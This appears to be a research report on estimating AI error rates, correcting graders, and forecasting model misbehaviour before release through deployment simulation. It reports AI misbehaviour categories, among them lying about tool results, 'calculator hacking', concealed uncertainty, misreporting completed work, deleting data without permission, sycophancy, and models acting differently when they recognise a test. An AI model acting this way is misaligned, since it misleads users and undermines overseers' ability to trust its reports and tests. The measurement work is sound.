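Measuring a grader's mistakes on one model and reusing the result for another can mislead. Suppose the grader flags 8% of an old model's responses and 6% of a new model's. If it catches 80% of bad responses and wrongly flags 4% of good ones for both models, their error rates are 5.3% and 2.6%, so the new model would seem to have halved its errors. But if the grader wrongly flags only 2% of the new model's good responses, perhaps because they are written more clearly, the new model's true error rate is 5.1%. In one of Fiedler's tests, applying the same correction to both models favoured the wrong one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends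 measuring the grader's mistakes separately on each model.

### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to correct a grader. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any situation in which researchers have many predictions from a machine-learning system and a few trusted measurements. For an error rate, the simplest version is

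estimate = machine's rate on all responses + (human rate − machine's rate on the responses people checked)

Suppose a model flags 8.0% of 100,000 responses as wrong. People check a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and find errors in 5.0%, while the model flagged 7.7% of the same 1,000. The model's rate is 2.7 points too high on the checked responses, so the estimate for all 100,000 is 8.0 − 2.7 = 5.3%.

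*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that an estimate combining human and machine grades in this way stays unbiased even if the machine grader is biased. A bad grader makes the estimate less precise, and can make its interval wider than one based on the human grades alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much weight to give the machine's grades.

The gain can be modest when errors are rare. For the grader with a 4% false-positive rate, 1,000 human grades alone would give a margin of error of about 1.38 percentage points. The simple version of prediction-powered inference would reduce it to 1.35. The best weight, about one half, would reduce it to 1.08, the same margin as if people had graded roughly 1,640 responses.

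In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than the older correction when the grader was weak. Lee and colleagues favour the older correction because it still works when the human-checked responses come from a different mix of requests than the traffic being measured, as long as the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same for both. A developer with access to its own logs can avoid most of this dispute by randomly sampling the human-checked responses from the traffic it wants to measure.

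Both methods treat the human grades as correct. If people miss real errors that the grading model catches, as OpenAI's checkers did, either correction can make a good measurement less accurate. Giving the human graders more time and better sources would improve the estimate more than a better formula would.

### Studies that graded real conversations

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports that human graders found errors in 31.4% of 800 responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The responses came from 25 models between April and August 2023. Error rates were highest, at 60%, for mathematics and for questions about dates and times.

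Of the 251 responses with errors, 157 (about 20% of all responses) conflicted with facts, 85 conflicted with the user's request, and 9 contradicted themselves or the conversation. When one user asked how to make amphetamine, the model described the drug instead. The study counts this as an error, although a developer might have wanted that response.

Errors tended to occur in the same conversations. Each of the 400 conversations had two responses. In 163 conversations (40.8%), at least one response was wrong, and in 88 of those, both were. If errors had been independent, about 53% of conversations would have contained at least one. The 800 responses therefore carry about as much information as 510 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to 4.

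The 31.4% is the error rate for a selected sample, not for the whole collection. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and removed toxic ones and most of those that asked for stories or code. This left about 25,600 of the original million. They then grouped these by topic and took the conversations closest to the centre of each group, so unusual requests were unlikely to be selected.

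The study also tested six models as graders. Qwen-3-32B did best overall. It caught 65% of the errors, and 63% of the responses it flagged contained one. This implies it wrongly flagged about 17% of the good responses. On traffic with a 5% error rate, it would flag about 19% of responses, and five out of six of those flags would be false.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, graded far more conversations, but with a model, Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed 100,000 English conversations from WildChat that people had with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the user's reaction revealed the failure, and the rest were mixed.

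"Failure" here covers much more than false statements. It includes misunderstanding what the user wanted. The most common category, which Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, covers conversations that end abruptly after a poor response. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), which also uses WildChat, points out that people may stop because they got what they wanted or because they gave up. If Claude counted some satisfied users as walkaways, both the 63% and the share of invisible failures are too high.

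Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of their judgments about failure, but that doesn't show that 94% were right. Both graders worked from the same list of signals, such as frustration, which models had already extracted from the conversations. When they read the conversations themselves, they agreed 86% of the time.

On 2,000 single-message conversations from WildChat, the original responses failed 41.7% of the time, while responses from four newer models to the same messages failed less than 10% of the time.

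Other tests draw on real conversations but don't estimate an average error rate. *HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) selected difficult queries that people had sent to chatbots, using an older model's failures to identify them. *WildHallucinations* (2024) took the names of people, places and other things from real chats but wrote new prompts about them.

The public collections also have unusual users. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests to write prompts for image generators, and that people in LMSYS-Chat-1M more often test what a model can do. Much of LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena. These rates can't be combined with OpenAI's 4.8% to show a trend, because the studies cover different models, people and kinds of error.

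### Ratings, retries and discarded code

Grading is slow, so companies also watch what users do after a response. They can count low ratings, repeated or rephrased requests, and conversations that end suddenly. These signals are quick to collect, but studies that compare them with graded responses suggest they are poor substitutes for an error rate.

High ratings don't mean that a response is right. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people rated answers about stalking and harassment through phones and other devices. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and the rest. *WikiChat* (2023) reports that some of the 40 participants in a test praised conversations with GPT-4 without noticing false statements in them.

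Low ratings often have causes other than errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) examined 283 comments from an AI reviewer of scientific papers that users had voted down. After the researchers removed one upload that accounted for 41 of the votes, a model judged about 34% of the remaining comments to be wrong. Many of the others were trivial or asked too much of the reviewed papers' authors.

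Rephrased requests and corrections are more common than ratings, but they are hard to count. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that more than half of users' messages after the first contained feedback, mostly negative. When they asked GPT-4o-mini to find this feedback, it detected 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

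Even a clear complaint may not mean that the model made an error. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and only later says that it should be vegan. A model judged that only 47.9% of the negative feedback in real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A person who checked 165 of these judgments agreed with 86% of them.

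User feedback can still contain information that a model grader lacks. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise their responses with and without the user's feedback, then looked at cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the problem. Another model, asked which revision was better, chose the fixed one in only 34% to 54% of those cases in real conversations. However, the graders' judgments of what counted as fixed matched human judgments only weakly on real conversations.

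Users may leave instead of giving feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found this was especially common among inexperienced users, some of whom said they hadn't known they could give feedback. A product that attracts many beginners could therefore receive fewer complaints per error.

Programming leaves a more concrete record, because researchers can see whether people keep the code. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. Developers objected to or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns. Yet a model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and human ratings of 100 sessions were similar. Discarding code and correcting an agent are often part of getting a task done.

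Code that developers keep can still be flawed. When agents wrote nearly all the code, developers kept a larger share of it (65%), but the result had about 3.8 times as many security problems per line as code people wrote themselves. Developers may have kept more of the agents' code because they did less checking.

The same ambiguity affects code after a project accepts it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 182 projects in which agents' code lasted about as long as people's but needed more bug fixes. The paper also warns that results can depend on choices such as whether to count third-party code copied into the project.

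In principle, a developer could treat any of these signals as a very weak grader and correct for its mistakes. Suppose users react visibly to 12% of errors and 1% of good responses. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, 0.11. A redesigned feedback button could easily raise visible reactions by half a percentage point, which would raise the estimated error rate by about 4.5 points. The signals are more useful for choosing which responses to oversample, because the weighting then removes their bias.

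### Analysing conversations that nobody reads

Developers can't publish private conversations, and having staff read large numbers of them would intrude on users' privacy. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations without that intrusion. A model first summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then uses these to group similar summaries into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and description, and arranges the clusters into broader categories.

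To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it assigned 94% of them to the right category. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. Judging whether a response was correct is much harder, and a model that does this for each conversation will make the same mistakes as other model graders. Anthropic's estimates of how often Claude succeeds come from this kind of grading.

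However, Clio can help find a grader's mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues took clusters of similar conversations and compared how often software flagged them as harmful with how a second model judged them. The software often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and discussions of monsters' combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. It also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. The same method could reveal subjects on which a grader that checks facts is systematically wrong.

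Clio can miss rare problems because it leaves out clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study of Clio's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a problem that affected fewer than one in 2,000 might therefore never appear as its own cluster, even if it was dangerous.

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's sampling, count the conversations it excluded or check Claude's judgments against the original text. Other developers' internal studies have the same limitation. A company could make its error rate easier to assess by publishing the number of responses it graded, how it chose them, and the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates. Readers would still have to trust that the company followed the procedure it described.

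Researchers can also ask users for their logs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected more than 125,000 conversations from 300 volunteers, along with the model that wrote each response and any ratings the users had given. Volunteers needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample leaves out occasional users. They also answered a survey. In a similar study, researchers could ask users which errors they had noticed and compare their answers with grades of the models' responses.

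## Can errors in use be forecast before release?

An unreleased model has no production traffic to grade, but its developer can test it on requests people sent to its predecessor. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and uses it to forecast how often new models will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with the models' behavior after release.

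### Replaying old conversations

The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and removes everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
4. A grading model labels each response for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of responses with each kind is the forecast.
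5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

Let p(q) be the chance that the new model misbehaves on request q, where q includes the whole conversation so far. If w_old(q) is that request's share of traffic before the release and w_new(q) its share afterwards, then

forecast = Σ w_old(q) × p(q)

actual rate = Σ w_new(q) × p(q)

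The forecast will be right if people ask the new model for much the same things as they asked the old one and the replay reproduces p(q) accurately. Neither condition holds exactly. For example, the earlier responses in each replayed conversation come from the old model.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven cover disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others cover deceptive or evasive conduct, such as lying about a tool's results. The data exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

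### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which come from conversations that earlier models handled badly. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

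Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. Without these three cases, simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10. When smaller changes are also counted, simulation scored 20 out of 27 and the challenging prompts 16 out of 27.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 responses would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 category-release pairs, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

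A high correlation between forecast and actual rates is easy to get, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The rates published for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

The simulation was closer than this no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in responses per 100,000.

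| | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast was most accurate for lying about tools, the rate of which more than tripled, almost exactly as predicted. It was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That rate was forecast to fall, but it rose to 21 times the predicted value.

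Simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know beforehand which categories will change, so it can't use simulation only for those. Still, a warning that one kind of deception is about to triple is probably worth some small errors in other categories.

OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not beat either alternative by more than chance could explain. The April forecasts beat the challenging prompts, but after the team corrected a mistake that had made the prompts look worse, the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). OpenAI made the forecasts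 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### Changing requests and imperfect replays

A forecast can fail because people's requests change or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates for each behaviour:

- F, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 answering requests sent to GPT-5.2
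- S, from GPT-5.4 answering a replay of requests sent to GPT-5.4
- A, the actual rate in GPT-5.4's traffic

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

F / A = (F / S) × (S / A)

F and S differ only in the conversations, so F/S measures the effect of changing requests. S and A differ only in how the model produced its responses, so S/A measures the effect of the replay. If F were 10, S 20 and A 60, changing requests would account for a factor of 2 and the replay for a factor of 3. The two effects can also cancel. If F were 20, S 10 and A 20, the forecast would be exactly right even though each effect was a factor of 2.

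The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the system it used to generate responses and the one behind ChatGPT, and has since fixed this.

Requests seem to matter less, at least between models as similar as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A model with new abilities or tools could attract quite different requests, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't cover such a model. In the typical category, the error rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, though updates to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this variation. Sampling only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

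Agents are the hardest to replay because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. To replay its own staff's coding tasks, OpenAI had another language model simulate the response to each command. This simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only versions of online services.

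In a test of the replay's realism, a judge model compared a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Do models behave differently when they recognize a test?

Test results can also mislead when a model recognizes that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it identifies a prompt as a test would misbehave more often in use than its results suggest. Selecting hard questions for a test has the opposite effect, making errors look more common than they are in use.

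Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by asking a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of the model's work came from real users or tests. The copy labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The real conversations it mislabeled mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

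This shows that traditional tests are easy to recognize, but not that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in them. The detector read a finished transcript and was told to look for a test, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is being tested. The detector also relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in its written reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the group of tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. It never did so in capability tests. Another model read the reasoning and judged that such thoughts influenced decisions more in alignment tests than in replayed conversations, but reading the reasoning can't establish cause. A better experiment would be to give GPT-5.2 the same tasks with and without the signs of a test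 and compare what it does.

Models sometimes recognize replays as tests too. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. The reduction was about 57% in tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so awareness stated in Astra's reasoning doesn't explain its better result, though a model could recognize a test without saying so.

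Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1% of its own samples from Astra at one high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, OpenAI included forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol in the model's system card. It replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations with both Sol and GPT-5.5 and compared the two replays. If an imperfect replay raises or lowers both models' rates by the same factor, the error cancels out.

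OpenAI forecast that the overall amount of disallowed content would stay about the same. It expected disallowed sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed responses about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected Sol to be about 30% less likely to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient 10% threshold for significance and didn't correct for testing many categories. If it tested 20 categories and none had really changed, about two would still pass that threshold on average.

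To check the replay, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method too much.

OpenAI checked one forecast for Sol against its staff's real use of the model. The replay of internal coding tasks suggested that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored staff use, it saw increases similar in size to those forecast.

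In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the shift from challenging prompts to production traffic but complained that changes in method make many results impossible to compare with those in earlier system cards. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) includes deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

### Forecasts by outsiders

Outside researchers can replay public conversations in place of OpenAI's private logs. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. From the WildChat replays, they also correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

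*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real ones was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not whether a model errs in 2% or 5% of responses.

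The forecast errors were much larger for six categories, including fabricated facts, that the study links to agents and tools. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and seldom involve agents or tools. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to judge deception. Hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average forecast error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

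Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the responses. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing models with invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The agreement could also mean that both methods mostly detect common, mild faults, in which case neither provides much information about rare, serious ones.

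### Trials with a small group of users

Before a full release, a developer can run an A/B test, which gives the new model to a random group of users and compares it with the old one. The test uses real requests in the real product, so it avoids the errors of a replay. It also captures how people respond to the new model, but exposes them to its mistakes.

In early A/B tests of GPT-5's faster version, OpenAI found that sycophancy fell slightly more than on a fixed set of messages. OpenAI had good reason to check, because it had rolled back a GPT-4o update only months earlier over sycophancy and had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. A model trained this way can learn to score well without improving much in use, but the live results suggest that this improvement was real.

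The close match between the offline and live results may be partly luck, because the offline score measures how sycophantic the responses were, while the live figures measure how much less common sycophancy became. Sycophancy also fell more among paying users than among free ones, so one model can improve by different amounts for different groups. OpenAI also published an offline score for GPT-5's reasoning version (0.040, slightly better than the faster version's 0.052), but no live result to compare it with.

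### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

A replay can only reveal failures that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million responses has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed responses. If a product gave a billion responses a day, its users would still meet that failure about 100 times a day.

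Unknown kinds of failure are harder to find than known ones because no grader is designed to detect them. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour that occurs in about 2.9 of every 100,000 responses would appear 20 times on average and would very rarely appear fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, which suggests that no new misbehaviour was more common than that, if the assumption holds. The main evidence for the assumption is that the audit, run on a replay for GPT-5.1, would have caught calculator hacking before release, but this is only one case and the behaviour was fairly common.

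Developers could better estimate rare failures of a known kind by grading more of the conversations that seem risky, then correcting for the oversampling. Another approach is to extrapolate, as Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They begin with each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, so a developer can calculate how likely a specific harmful answer is, even if the chance is tiny, without waiting for the model to give it.

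The largest elicitation probability in a sample tends to grow as the sample does. Jones and colleagues found that it grows in a regular way, so that for n requests

−log(largest probability) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the test results. Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies the left side of the formula by two-thirds. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the riskiest of a million about a 1-in-60 chance. A test of 10,000 requests in which nothing went wrong could thus give warning of a failure that users would soon encounter.

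Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The method works only if researchers specify which behaviour to look for, and it assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones. Neither extrapolation nor a larger replay would reveal a failure that occurs only when people use a tool the old model didn't have.

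### Would the method work for factual mistakes?

Most of the 20 categories are misbehaviours, and none measures ordinary factual mistakes. The closest, fabricated facts, covers only statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates that they aren't. GPT-5.4 did this in about 0.3% of responses, while GPT-5 made a major factual error in 4.8% of its responses to realistic prompts. These rates come from different models and graders. But when a model gets a date wrong, its reasoning usually doesn't indicate the mistake, so this category would miss it.

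OpenAI suggests that deployment simulation could forecast any property of a model's behaviour. Its published tests of the method don't include factual accuracy, and the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra report factual errors only for conversations that users had flagged.

Factual mistakes should be easier to forecast in some ways. They are common enough that a few thousand replayed responses would give a fairly precise error rate. Evaluation awareness probably matters less too, because recognizing a test doesn't help a model recall a fact. It might, however, lead the model to check its answer or abstain.

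Web search would make the replay harder. If someone asked in March who led a company, and the developer replays the question in May, the model will search a changed web, and the grader will need to know what was true in March. A replay may go badly wrong on behaviour connected with looking things up, since fabricated facts and calculator hacking were two of the categories with the largest underestimates.

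The developer uses the same grader to make the forecast and to check it, so a forecast can look accurate when it is wrong. Suppose the grader's mistakes turn a true error rate of 5% into a measured rate of 7.8%. Both the forecast and the later check would give 7.8%, and the forecast would look perfect. To forecast the true rate, the developer would also have to correct for the grader's mistakes.

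If factual errors are as predictable as the behaviours OpenAI has tested, a typical forecast for a model with a true error rate of 4.8% would be off by a factor of 1.5, at about 3.2% or 7.2%. Such a forecast would be too imprecise to show a small improvement over the previous model, but much closer to the rate users would meet than a 40% error rate on SimpleQA.
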